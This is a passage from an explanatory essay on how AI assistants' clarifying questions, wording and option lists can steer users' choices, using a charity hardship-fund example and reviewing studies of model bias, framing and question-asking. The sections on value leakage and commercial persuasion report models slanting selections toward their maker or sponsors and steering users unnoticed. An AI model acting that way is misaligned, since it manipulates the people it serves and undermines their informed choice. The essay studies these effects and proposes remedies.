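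A doctor has good reason to leave out treatments that would be useless or dangerous for the patient. But the patient's sense of having chosen was a poor guide to how much the doctor had narrowed the choice. If the same is true of the director, her satisfaction with the question "need or best use?" is weak evidence that it offered the right options.

### What models put on their lists

The same model writes an assistant's options and its recommendations, so a bias in one could appear in the other. In *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026) measured bias in recommendations with a method called ChoiceEval. They defined nine types of consumer, such as people on a budget and people who care most about quality. For each type, GPT-4o wrote 23 questions on each of ten topics, including laptops, universities and wine regions. In March 2025 the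 researchers put all 2,070 questions to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, each in a new chat, and extracted the top five recommendations from every answer.

Averaged over the ten topics, the brand or place each model recommended most often appeared in its top five in 70% to 76% of answers. For all three models, the most common recommendation was Tesla among electric cars, at around 90%, and Samsung among smartphones, at 91% or more. The researchers found that these preferences persisted across the types of consumer.

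Some of this is probably just good advice. Samsung makes phones at every price, so a fair list of five would usually include one. The researchers also picked each favourite after seeing the results, by taking the most frequent answer, and any model will have one. The results for places are harder to explain this way. The researchers were working from Sweden, yet nine of the ten cities that GPT-4o recommended most for a weekend away were in the United States, as were all ten of Gemini's. DeepSeek recommended nearly three European cities for each American one. The questions were in English and didn't say where the user lived, so the two American models may have based their answers on a guess about the typical user. That guess would have served a Swede who wanted a weekend away poorly, and another assistant would have offered quite different options.

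Those three models are now old. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones for a more specific problem, in which a model's values influence its answer when the user wouldn't want them to. In one test, the user has an interesting job at one company and a better-paid but less interesting offer from another. The user asks only for relevant research papers, with a two-sentence summary of each. The researchers swapped the company names and kept the rest of the message the same.

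The paper "Crafting a Job" argues that employees can reshape their own work, which makes a dull job offer look better. Claude Fable 5, a model made by Anthropic, listed the paper in 50% of answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in only 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. Its summaries of the paper also leaned slightly more toward leaving in the first case, averaging 60 versus 53 when another model scored them from 0 (stay) to 100 (leave).

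This is closer to choosing which readings to offer. The paper is real and relevant, so users have no reason to object when it is on the list, and when it is missing they can't tell that a different company name would have put it there. Claude Fable 5 mentioned a possible conflict of interest in 54.6% of its responses when Anthropic was making the offer. Most other models mentioned any bias less than 1% of the time, although OpenAI's models showed no bias in this test and so had nothing to disclose.

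Company loyalty is unlikely to affect a shortlist for a hardship fund, but the researchers found that other preferences influenced answers too. In another test, a group of friends gave each model two weekend plans and asked it to pick one at random, ignoring any preferences. The researchers had separately asked each model to rate 100 such activities. GPT-5.5's picks had a correlation of 0.82 with its ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. When it had a coin-flipping tool, the correlation fell to 0.14. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias at their highest reasoning setting.

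Betley and colleagues describe the biases towards a model's own company as small. They also developed most of their tests on Claude models, which may make those models look worse than others. Neither they nor Rienecker and colleagues tested clarifying questions. Suggesting a city or a research paper is a different task from listing what an instruction might mean, so the results don't show how often a director would get a slanted set of readings. The results are still a reason not to assume that a list is neutral just because every item on it is reasonable.

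### When the questioner has an interest

In an article for Bocconi University, the economist Martino Banchio imagines someone asking an assistant for a restaurant. The assistant asks about meat or fish, elegant or informal, and the budget. The questions are reasonable, but the user ends up feeling that the assistant chose the restaurant. Banchio explains that users make the final decision, but the assistant controls which options they see and in what order. This is helpful if its goals match the user's, but less so if one of the restaurants is paying for customers.

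The article draws on a mathematical model in *Controlling the Conversation* (Banchio, Liu and Perlroth, 2026). As in Groenendijk and Stokhof's account, each question divides a set of options into groups. The assistant knows how much it gains from each option. The user doesn't know the options individually, but can tell how good each group is on average. She picks the group with the highest average, the assistant divides that group again, and they continue until one option is left.

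Suppose the director could have any of four shortlists. If she saw them all, she would value need with a regional spread at 10, best use of the money at 6, longest wait at 2 and most children at 2. The assistant leans towards best use, perhaps because it is the easiest to score from the application forms, so it asks, "Do you want best use of the money, or something else?" Best use is worth 6 to her, and the other three are worth 4.7 on average, so she picks best use. If the assistant had asked, "Do you want need with a regional spread, or something else?", she would have compared 10 with an average of 3.3 and got her favourite. She would have answered honestly either way, but the result depends on which shortlist the assistant names in its question.

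This kind of steering has a limit. The four shortlists are worth 5 to her on average. Whenever she picks a group, its average is at least as high as that of the set it came from, so no series of questions can leave her with a shortlist worth less than 5, such as longest wait. Within that limit, though, she can lose out without knowing it. Banchio and colleagues prove that a user in their model never wishes she had picked a different group in an earlier round, because she only sees the averages.

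An assistant that knew all the user's values could get the best available result for itself with a single question. If it doesn't know them, a fixed order of questions is risky. For example, if it always proposes the option it gains most from first, this user may dislike that option, and the conversation may then end with the one it gains least from. The researchers show that the assistant's best protection against the worst case is to choose its first proposal at random, with higher chances for the options it gains more from. It then gets at least 1/(n − 1) of what it could have got by knowing the user's values, where n is the number of options, so with four shortlists it gets at least a third.

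The researchers also consider what happens if the assistant can hide some options instead of having to include every one in some group. If the user knows nothing about the hidden options and has nowhere else to go, the assistant does best by showing only its own favourite. If she can judge how good the hidden options are on average, and would leave whenever that average beat everything on offer, hiding never helps the assistant. So what protects her is what she knows independently of the conversation. The director knows that her fund serves several regions, so she might notice that the question leaves them out. But she hasn't read the applications, so she is less likely to notice if the assistant omits a kind of case that is common in this batch.

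This is a theoretical exercise, and the researchers present it as one. The user they describe has an odd kind of knowledge, since she can put an exact average on "something else" but can't think of anything in it. A real director might hear "something else" and immediately think of regions.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026) provides experimental evidence that assistants can steer people's choices when instructed to. In the experiment, 2,012 people chose an e-book to receive, using either an ordinary search engine or a conversation with a language model. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Of the people who used the search engine, 22.4% chose a sponsored book, about what chance would give. Of those who talked to a model instructed to persuade them, 61.2% did, and most didn't notice any promotion. Labelling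 the books "Sponsored" made no significant difference. These models could praise a book as well as choose when to mention it, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of selection. It also doesn't show that an assistant would steer people without instructions to promote anything.

### Remedies for a narrow list

The simplest remedy is to offer no list and ask, "What makes an application strong for this fund?" The director can then give any answer, including "a fair spread across our regions", even if the assistant hadn't thought of it. Survey researchers used to worry that open questions test how articulate people are. Geer (1988), in *What Do Open-Ended Questions Measure?*, checked this with US political surveys and found that almost everyone answered the open questions. The few who didn't seemed uninterested in the particular question rather than unable to answer open questions.

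Surveys mostly use closed questions. According to Geer (1991), in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, this is because open answers are difficult and expensive to code and analyse, not because open questions proved to be a poor measure of opinion. A language model can read a paragraph of free text in seconds, so an assistant has much less reason than a pollster to prefer a list of options.

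Even with an open question, the assistant chooses what to ask about. If it asks about "strong", it passes over late applications and relatives of staff. The director will also mention only what comes to mind at that moment, and Schuman and Presser's 4.6% result suggests that people can leave out things they would readily endorse. If she has no view yet, she may have nothing to say, like the undecided simulated users that Kim and colleagues tested. If she replies "the people who are really struggling", the assistant has to interpret that phrase too, since it could mean the poorest households or the ones whose circumstances have just collapsed.

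Adding "none of these" to a list keeps the reminders and tells the director that she may reject every reading. This keeps her from picking the less wrong of two wrong readings because she thinks she has to. But the voters in Pew Research Center's example were already free to give an answer that wasn't on the list, and few did. Writing the option out would probably work somewhat better, because those voters had to volunteer an answer the interviewer hadn't read to them.

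In the model from Banchio and colleagues, the question that best serves a self-interested assistant is "This one, or something else?" "Something else" covers every reading the assistant hasn't named, good and bad, and if the director picks it, the assistant decides what to name next. An empty box would be better, because the director could add her own reading to the set. She would still have to think of one, though, just after reading two other ideas about what "strongest" means.

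Another approach is to start with broad questions and narrow them down. Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, trained a model to do this for films. They started with complete descriptions of people's tastes and had a language model rank the details from general to specific. They then removed the details one by one, beginning with the most specific, and wrote a question to recover each one. A smaller model trained on these examples learned to choose the next question based on the information it already had, and to ask about genres before directors.

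Asking the more general question first avoids taking too much for granted. An assistant that began with "Should rent arrears count for more than credit-card debt?" would already have assumed that the ranking depends on need. But a language model judges which question is more general. With films that is mostly harmless, because few people would dispute that genre is broader than director. Need and regional balance can't be ordered this way, since neither contains the other. If the assistant has time for only one or two questions, it may ask only about whichever it counts as broader.

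A broad difference is also not always an important one. The rule against relatives of staff is so specific that it would come near the end of any general-to-specific sequence, yet breaking it makes the whole shortlist unusable. Broad groups can hide a good option too, as "something else" did when it combined the director's favourite shortlist with two she didn't want. The method's simulated users could not have revealed a gap in the questions, because they answered from a fixed description and replied "I don't know" to anything it didn't cover.

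The last remedy is a shorter version of handing over both shortlists, in which the assistant gives the director five names from each, with a line about each household. She no longer has to guess what the labels mean in practice, and she may spot a difference that no question mentioned. For example, if all five of the neediest households live in the same city, she can see that and object, even though the assistant never thought of regions. With an open question, she would have to remember regions unprompted. This fits what Kim and colleagues found with simulated users, but it is untested with people in the director's position.

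She can only notice what the assistant displays. If each line gives the household's income, debts and reason for applying but not its address, she can't learn anything about regions from the two samples. Leaving the address out may still be sensible, because it protects the applicants' privacy. She can also miss a problem because the sample is small. If three of the twenty households on a shortlist are related to staff, a random sample of five will miss all three about 40% of the time. A longer sample would catch more but take her longer to read, and at some point she would be doing the shortlisting herself. The assistant also decides which readings get a sample, and it can choose only from those it has thought of, in this case need and best use.

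The remedies work better together. The assistant could first ask the director what makes an application strong, then show sample results for her answer and for one or two readings she didn't mention. She would give her own idea before seeing the assistant's, and still be reminded of others. Survey designers do something similar when they ask an open question in a pilot study and turn the most common answers into the answer choices for the main survey.

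A developer with many charities as customers could build a list of readings for "strongest" in the same way, from what real directors had said they meant. The list would depend less on one model's habits, but it would still need a cut-off, because no director will go through forty readings. Cutting by frequency favours people who want what most others want, as guessing did in Park and colleagues' model. If one director in fifty wants priority for households that another charity has already turned away, that reading will probably be left out.

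## Do the wording of a question and the fact of being asked change what people choose?

Two accurate descriptions of the same reading can get different answers. Suppose "strongest" might mean the applications with the most complete household budgets. The assistant could ask the director, "Should I favour applicants who plan well?" or "Should I favour applicants who fill in forms well?" She would probably say yes to the first question and no to the second, even though the scoring rule and the resulting twenty names are the same.

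Both descriptions are fair, since a careful budget is some evidence of planning and some evidence that the applicant is used to paperwork. But the director would want to know both, and each question mentions only the one the assistant chose.

### Same options, different words

A framing effect is a change in people's choices caused by how the options are described rather than by the options themselves. Tversky and Kahneman (1981) gave the best-known demonstration in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a program that would save 200 people and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first program.

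A second group of 155 people chose between the same two programs, this time described in terms of deaths. Under the first program, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the first program.

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some starting point, and that each further life gained or lost affects them a little less than the one before. The words "saved" and "die" suggest different starting points. Saving 200 people for certain seems better than a one-third chance of saving 600, so most people choose the certain option, but losing 400 for certain seems worse than a two-thirds chance of losing 600, so most people gamble when the same outcomes are described as deaths.

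The hardship fund has a version of this problem. A grant would almost certainly get the courier back to work, but it has only a small chance of keeping the other family from being evicted. The courier looks like the better choice if the assistant asks how many households the director wants to be sure of helping, but the family does if it asks how many households she is prepared to see evicted.

One objection to the 1981 result was that "200 people will be saved" could mean "at least 200". The psychologist David Mandel argued that precise wording would remove or greatly reduce the effect. Joe and Leif (2013) reran the problem with precise wording in *Exactly*, a post on the research blog Data Colada, and found that the effect held.

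Many well-known findings in psychology have not held up when other researchers repeated the experiments. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, tested thirteen effects on 6,344 people in 36 samples, and the disease problem was among the ten that clearly replicated. But the effect was smaller than in 1981. Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, puts it at 53% to 67% of the original size.

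Gaines also ran his own version in the autumn of 2020, asking 1,000 Americans about their state's pandemic rules. Answers to the two wordings differed by only about 5 percentage points, which could have been chance. He compared this with 11 other estimates from the same year. None was as large as the 1981 result, but most were at least as large as the one from Klein and colleagues. The effect is real but usually much smaller than the famous figures, and sometimes it doesn't appear, for reasons nobody has established.

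There is little good evidence that knowing her job and taking it seriously protects the director from the effect of wording. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians. In Gaines's survey, the answers of people who knew someone who had died of COVID differed by about 20 points between the two wordings. This gap was larger than the one among other respondents, but the group was too small to rule out chance.

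### Order, defaults and one question at a time

The order of questions can also change people's answers. In an American survey from around 1950, people were more willing to let communist reporters into the United States if the interviewer had first asked whether communist countries should let American reporters in. Presumably, those who said yes to the first question felt bound to say yes to the second. Klein and colleagues found the same effect with North Korea in place of the communist countries. The director might agree that budgets should count, but not if the assistant has just asked whether a family should ever lose its home over a badly completed form.

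Klein and colleagues also repeated a wording experiment from 1941. In the original, 62% of people said no when asked whether the United States should allow speeches against democracy, but only 46% said yes when asked whether it should forbid them. The replication found a larger effect in the same direction. So the director could easily answer no to both "Should I let through applications without a budget?" and "Should I reject applications without a budget?", and the assistant's choice of verb would then determine whether those applications get through.

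Asking about one thing at a time can also lead people to choose a worse combination. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two choices together. In the first, 84% took a sure $240 over a 25% chance of winning $1,000. In the second, 87% took a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. Each choice is reasonable alone, and 73% of people made both. Together they amount to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two rejected options together give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in either case. Another 86 people were shown the combined versions, and all of them chose the better one.

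An assistant that splits an instruction into several short questions risks the same mistake. The director might say that need should count, and then that the fund should prefer problems a grant can fully solve. Few households score highly on both, so her two sensible answers could produce a list of middling cases that she would reject if she saw it.

A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. An assistant that writes "I'll rank by need unless you object" sets a default. People tend to keep defaults, partly because changing them takes effort and partly because they prefer whatever is already in place, a tendency called status quo bias.

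### The same effects in a chat

Most of this research used questionnaires. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026) instead tested framing and status quo bias in conversations with a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o mini. The final sample was 1,648 people recruited online.

Each participant first had a short conversation with a chatbot on an unrelated subject. In the simple version, the chatbot asked yes-or-no questions such as "Do you like listening to pop music?" In the complex version, it described a series of performers by comparing them with one another. For example, the second did twice as many shows as the first, and the third earned half as much as the first. Participants had to say which performer they preferred and why, and then remember the details of the fourth. They rated this version as much more mentally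 demanding than the simple one.

The chatbot then presented one of six decisions. Three tested framing, and each had two wordings. The other three tested status quo bias. In these, the chatbot described one option as the current arrangement to some participants, but described neither option that way to others. For example, participants imagined that they taught at one college and had an offer from another.

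Pilli and Nallur measured each effect with Cohen's h, which expresses the difference between two percentages. When choices are close to an even split, an h of 0.2 is a shift of about 10 percentage points, 0.5 is about 25 and 0.8 is about 39. The original disease result has an h of about 1.05.

| Decision | What varied | h after simple dialogue | h after complex dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two plans against a disease | Wording of the outcomes | 0.21 | 0.73* |
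| Choice of restaurant | Distance in miles or in minutes | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Public transport or car | A message about sustainability | 0.23 | 0.57* |
| Allocating a budget | Which option was the status quo | 0.78* | 0.79* |
| Making an investment | Which option was the status quo | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Choosing a college job | Which option was the status quo | 0.46* | 0.58* |

*Statistically significant.

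Two of the three framing effects were statistically significant after the complex conversation, and none were after the simple one. Pilli and Nallur conclude that a demanding conversation makes people more susceptible to framing, which agrees with earlier experiments on mental load. If so, the director is most susceptible when her conversation with the assistant has already been long and complicated.

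The data support this less strongly than the paper suggests. If the 548 people in the framing experiment were evenly divided, about 46 saw each version of each problem, so a 95% confidence interval should extend about 0.4 on either side of the estimate. The published intervals extend only about 0.2. With the wider intervals, the difference between simple and complex conversations could be due to chance for both problems, but the significant effects after the complex conversation would remain significant.

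Status quo bias was strong in two of the three problems, whichever conversation came first. This counts against stating an assumption instead of asking, because "I have ranked them by need" makes need the status quo. But a job someone already holds is a more substantial status quo than an assistant's first guess, and people may have better reasons to keep it. No participant had to accept or reject an assumption made by the chatbot.

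### Preferences that form in the answering

If the director had a settled view about what "strongest" should mean, we wouldn't expect a change of verb to alter it. One explanation for results like these is that people often have no preference until someone asks for one. This is the theory of constructed preferences, which comes mostly from the work of the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic. In 1971 they reported that people may choose one gamble over another and yet put a higher price on the gamble they rejected. Slovic later argued that people form a judgment when they need one, from whatever considerations seem relevant at that moment, rather than consulting a complete ranking of options in their heads.

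The form of the question could similarly affect the director's answer. If the assistant asked her to choose between the family facing eviction and the courier, she might readily choose the family. But she might give the courier a higher score if it asked her to rate each application out of 100, because scoring would make her think about how much the grant would achieve. Ranking all three hundred applications by her scores would then produce a different list from ranking them by her choices.

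On this theory, a question to an undecided director gives her some of the considerations she uses to form a view, so whoever wrote the question has helped create the value she reports.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the theory to the ratings that developers collect from people to train language models. They looked for cases where the same person had rated the same thing more than once, or had rated two things that meant the same. One person rated the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated the harmfulness of two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and gave one 100 and the other 0, although the requests differed in little more than their technical phrasing.

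Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish people who construct a preference from people who have none and answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. The rater who gave three scores to "Hello" probably had no view about it. A constructed preference contains some information, because it reflects considerations the person cares about, even if a different question would have brought out others.

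The theory is easy to overstate, because many answers change little with the wording. In the same data, people rated three pairs of requests that the researchers judged equivalent. The two ratings were within 15 points of each other on a 100-point scale in 71% of cases, and differed by more than 30 points in 17%. Even in the 1981 experiment, where changing the wording moved the vote by 50 percentage points, up to half of the students may have chosen the same option under either wording.

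Ghafouri and colleagues accept that genuine preferences exist, and list four signs of them. Such preferences are stable over time, hold up when the question is reworded, predict what the person does, and fit with the person's other attitudes. The director's objection to giving grants to relatives of staff would probably pass all four tests. She would still object next month, however the question was worded, and would act on her objection if a case came up. Someone who questions her carefully can discover this objection without worrying that the questions created it.

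Her view on how to weigh need against usefulness is less likely to pass, since she may never have had to rank the two. Unfortunately, such cases are where the assistant most needs to ask. When she has a firm and well-known view, the assistant can often infer it from context, so the remaining value judgments are more likely to concern things she hasn't settled.

A preference that the director forms while answering can still be hers. If she would choose need after any fair question, it matters little that she hadn't decided beforehand. If she would choose need under three wordings out of four, she leans towards it, and the assistant could reasonably act on that. But if her answer simply follows the wording, the assistant has in effect chosen the reading, while she believes that she did. For a developer, then, it matters less whether she had a view before the question than whether a different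 question would have changed her answer.

### What people do after they have answered

Answering a question may also change how people treat the work that follows. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, tested this with 180 people. Each did three tasks from a set of six, such as finding a flat in Chicago or choosing a smart lock and arranging its installation. Every task had three parts, each with a fixed requirement and an open preference. For instance, the lock had to be in place within a week, but participants could prefer to install it themselves or pay for an installation visit.

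Half of the participants got the assistant's answer immediately. The other half first answered two clarifying questions, on two of the three parts, and the assistant's answer then followed the preferences they gave. Where the assistant asked nothing, the researchers picked a preference at random. They prepared all the answers in advance so they could plant faults. One of each participant's three answers met every requirement, and the other two each broke one. A faulty answer about the lock might respect the participant's wish to install it but include a bracket that would take two weeks to arrive.

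People who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each of the assistant's answers, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They accepted 60% of answers unchanged, compared with 46% for the others. They accepted more of the correct answers (76% compared with 61%) but also more of the faulty ones (52% compared with 39%). They also felt that the assistant understood them better, were more satisfied and saw less need to double-check, but they didn't report trusting it significantly more.

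Participants who had answered questions accepted 60% of faulty answers when the fault was in a part the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it was elsewhere. The group without questions accepted 39%, so most of the extra acceptance of faulty answers came from the parts that the questions covered. Participants who wanted changes wrote down what they would ask for. Counting every faulty answer, including those on which they wrote nothing, they named the fault in 23% of cases when the assistant had asked about that part and in 37% when it hadn't.

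The results on detection are less clear across the two groups as a whole. Participants named the fault in 30% of faulty answers after questions and in 38% without them. When the researchers revealed the faults at the end, participants said they had noticed 40% and 50% of them respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the study doesn't establish that questions make people worse at finding faults, though it was too small to rule this out.

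People who had answered questions were readier to accept both correct and faulty answers, but they told the two apart about as well as people who had not. The gap in acceptance between the two kinds of answer was 24 percentage points with questions and 22 without. Some of the higher acceptance was justified rather than careless, because the answers they were given fitted their preferences, while the other group's answers followed preferences chosen at random. Requests for changes on grounds of taste fell from 19% to 11%.

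Whether this is a good trade depends on how often the assistant makes mistakes. Two thirds of the answers in the experiment were faulty. If only one in ten had been, and people had behaved the same way, questions would have led them to accept about 13 more correct answers and about one more faulty answer in every hundred. That may be fine for a restaurant booking, but for the hardship fund, the extra faulty shortlist could mean that a household wrongly loses its grant.

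The design can't show that being asked changed people's behaviour. Participants in the question group were asked questions and also got answers that suited them, and either could have made them relax. Zheng and colleagues suggest that both did. Researchers could separate the two effects by asking people questions and ignoring their replies, or by giving them well-suited answers without asking.

The prepared answers impose other limits. In ordinary use, a model might make fewer mistakes after asking a question because it has more information, but here the number of mistakes was the same by design. Each mistake broke a requirement shown on the same screen. Participants would presumably have been quicker to notice a mistake that contradicted a preference they had just expressed, but none did. The answers were about 200 words long, and no participant had to live with the choice of lock or flat.

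The director has more at stake, but she could make the same mistake. Suppose she has told the assistant that relatives of staff are ineligible, and it asks her whether to rank by need. She says yes. The shortlist is clearly in order of need, and the explanation refers to her answer, but a caretaker's sister is fourth on the list. The director may not think to check whether everyone on the list is eligible, because she has already settled how to rank them.

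### Better wording and later checks

To balance a slanted question, the assistant can describe what it would count, "applications with every line of the budget page completed", instead of praising applicants who plan well. It can add that a completed page may reflect planning or just practice with forms. This is clearly better than either of the original questions, but the assistant still has to decide what counts as balanced, since a budget page might reflect many other things.

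Mentioning both sides doesn't reliably cancel the effect of each, either. Gaines gave a third group a version that stated both the deaths and the lives saved, and they chose the certain option more often than either of the other two groups. There may be no neutral wording, in which case the most an assistant can do is include everything important.

An assistant could test its wordings on simulated users before asking real ones. Pilli and Nallur had seven language models predict their participants' choices, and the GPT-4 models came closest to reproducing the human biases, although accuracy varied from problem to problem. A model that can predict which wording will push people towards an answer could use this ability to correct the slant, or to steer people towards a chosen answer.

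Another proposal is to state the drawbacks of every option. Zheng and colleagues did this in all their questions. Participants choosing earbuds, for example, could have a pair that wouldn't fall off, "but something clamped to your head the whole ride", or a pair that fitted in a pocket but might work loose on a rough road. The word "clamped" makes the first drawback sound worse than it is. Participants accepted more faulty answers even though they had seen the drawbacks. This isn't surprising, because a drawback is relevant to choosing an option but gives people no reason to check the work afterwards. The researchers didn't test questions without drawbacks, so it isn't known whether stating them helped participants choose.

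The assistant could also ask the question in two ways and compare the answers. If the director chooses need both when asked whom to help and when asked whom to turn away, her answer probably doesn't depend on the wording. If her answers differ, the assistant should tell her, since she may want to think about it or take it to her trustees.

A director giving the same answer twice is only modest evidence that she has a view. Suppose 30% of directors have no view and answer at random, while the rest always answer consistently. Half of those with no view will give the same answer twice by chance, so 18% of the directors whose answers match have no view. The second question also takes more of her time (see "What does asking too often cost?"), and if it comes straight after the first, she will probably recognise it and repeat her answer to be consistent. It works better to vary the form, by asking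 about the principle first and later asking her to choose between two actual households.

Consistent answers also can't reveal a misunderstanding. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that people can interpret a word differently and each apply their own interpretation consistently. If the director takes "need" to mean low income and the assistant takes it to mean debt, she can answer "need" to every version of the question and still get the wrong list.

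Some problems are easier to catch once the work is done. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the assistant check its own answer most carefully in the parts it asked about, since users are likely to check those less carefully. This is the easiest remedy to recommend, because checking twenty names against a list of staff relatives doesn't require the assistant to judge what matters and takes none of the director's time. Zheng and colleagues also suggest asking the user to compare the result with specific requirements rather than asking whether it looks all right. They warn against marking a topic as "covered", which could make people check it even less. They didn't test any of these ideas.

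Checking the reading itself is harder. The assistant could show the director the three households that only just made the shortlist and the three that would have replaced them if she had chosen best use of the money, and ask whether she still prefers the first three. As with the sample shortlists, real cases may bring out considerations that the original question missed. But by then the first three are already on the list, and status quo bias favours keeping them there. The assistant could reduce this bias by showing all six households in random order, without saying which are on the list, and asking her to pick three.

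## How often do language models ask, and how often do they assume?

In tests published in 2026, most language models usually went ahead without asking a clarifying question. The newest models seem to ask more often than older ones, but most of their questions aren't about anything the user left out.

### How researchers measure asking

Most tests start with a complete instruction and remove some of the detail. Suppose the director's instruction was "shortlist the twenty households in greatest need, leaving out relatives of staff". A researcher could replace "households in greatest need" with "strongest households", or delete the rule about relatives, then give the result to a model and check its response against the full instruction.

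*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) sorts responses to a gap in the instructions into three classes. The model can ask, state an assumption and carry on, or be unaware, meaning that nothing in its reasoning or answer shows it noticed the gap. A model that noticed the gap but didn't mention it would also count as unaware.

Researchers can shorten an instruction and compare a model's success on it with its success on the full version. To find out how much a question would have helped, some researchers have a simulated user reply to it. *AM-Bench* instead leaves questions unanswered and estimates their benefit by substituting the same agent's average score on the full instruction wherever the agent asked. These estimates are probably generous, because they assume that the reply would have supplied everything missing and that the agent would have used it as well as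 if it had been there from the start.

If a model asks a clarifying question 20% of the time when an instruction is missing a detail, it may be responding to the missing detail, or it may ask 20% of the time whatever the instruction. To find out which, researchers also need to measure how often it asks when the instruction is already clear.

### Recognising ambiguity and answering anyway

Su and Cardie tested ten models on 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 had several valid readings. For example, the answer to "Who played Annie?" depends on which version is meant. Each model had to answer every question and, separately, judge whether it was ambiguous.

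Eight of the ten models correctly labelled between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous questions. When they had to answer, no model asked for clarification on more than 4.9% of them, and seven asked on fewer than 1%.

Su and Cardie conclude that models often know a question is ambiguous but don't show it. Their evidence that models rarely asked is strong, but their evidence that models knew is weaker, because many models also called clear questions ambiguous. GPT-4o labeled 80% of the ambiguous questions and 62% of the clear ones as ambiguous. For Qwen2.5-14B the figures were 70% and 68%, so it barely distinguished between the two. GPT-4.1 did better, at 76% and 52%.

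If GPT-4o asked whenever it judged something ambiguous, it would interrupt a director over most of her clear requests. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked most often, but it didn't seem to be reacting to ambiguity. It asked for clarification on 4.9% of the ambiguous questions and 5.4% of the clear ones.

The set-up also discouraged questions, since the models had instructions to answer directly and nobody was there to reply. A small model, GPT-5 nano, classified the responses, and its labels are slightly inconsistent. They show GPT-4.1 answering 99.5% of the ambiguous questions, asking for clarification on 0.3% and refusing none, yet only 91.7% of its responses were labelled as answers without a question or refusal. Errors of that size could change the ranking of the models, but they couldn't explain why GPT-4o flagged 80% of the ambiguous questions and asked for clarification on 0.5%.

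Models were also more likely than people to point out that a name could refer to several people or things, and less likely to point out unclear scope. "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" has unclear scope, because the answer could be a continent, a front or a single battle. An assistant with the same habits would be more likely to ask the director which of two Khan families she meant than to ask whether "local households" meant the city or the whole county.

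The ten models, which include GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were already old when the study appeared in May 2026, so these rates may not hold for newer models.

### Newer models and what they ask about

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine more recent models as agents that use a web browser. It included 38 information tasks, such as comparing products on live websites, and 36 action tasks, such as ordering food or sending an email on copies of real sites. Another model, GPT-5.6-terra, played 44 characters, including retired people and managers with a deadline. It rewrote each instruction as the character might have phrased it, often leaving things out or adding a personal condition. The agent saw only the rewritten request and could ask the character up to five questions.

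The table shows how often each agent asked at least one question when a character made the request. It also gives the total number of questions and the share about a requirement the user left out.

| Model | Asked on information tasks (%) | Asked on action tasks (%) | Questions | About something left out (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.0 | 53.5 | 158 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.8 | 49.3 | 122 | 27 |
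| MiniMax M3 | 4.6 | 40.3 | 96 | 21 |
| Kimi K3 | 4.6 | 22.9 | 55 | 36 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 3.3 | 16.7 | 31 | 10 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 3.3 | 27.1 | 64 | 23 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.0 | 31.2 | 65 | 42 |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 9 | 33 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0 | 6.4 | 9 | 33 |

All nine asked more often on action tasks, where a mistake could mean a wrong purchase or an email to the wrong person. Much of the increase came from runs in which the user wanted to review the work before the agent went ahead. Agents asked in 78% of those runs, mostly to confirm, compared with 16% of the runs in which the user told them to act. Checking a purchase with a user who wants to approve it is sensible, but it seldom reveals that the agent has misunderstood what the user wants to buy.

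Users left out the most detail on information tasks, and seven of the nine models asked clarifying questions in fewer than 5% of those runs. GPT-6 Astra asked in 23.0%, but it also asked in 21.1% when it received the complete original instruction. The second figure comes from only 38 runs, so the comparison is rough, but there is little sign that the missing details prompted its questions.

Of the 609 questions, 24% concerned something the user had left out, 53% concerned something they had already stated, and 23% were unrelated to any requirement of the task. GPT-6 Astra asked more than twice as many questions as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but slightly fewer of them were about omissions (roughly 24 compared with 27). If the director had said "rank by need", most questions from an assistant like these would ask her to confirm it or concern something that didn't matter.

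The 24% is uncertain because it depends on a model's judgment of which requirements the user had already mentioned. Two human annotators agreed with the model on 85% to 88% of requirements, but much of that agreement could be chance, since the model counted 83% of requirements as mentioned.

Better questions would not have prevented most of the failures. Average task completion fell from 69% with the original instructions to 44% with the characters' requests. Among the runs that did worse, 17.1% lost points only on requirements the user never mentioned. In 59.9%, the agent acted on what the user said but still got it wrong, either because it misread the request or because it understood the request but failed to carry it out.

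### The same model in different software

How often an agent asks also depends on its harness, the software that supplies the model's context and carries out its tool calls. *AM-Bench* paired five models with four harnesses and ran each pair three times on every version of 48 tasks. Across all the unclear versions, agents asked in an average of 26.6% of runs with a harness called NullClaw and in 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three.

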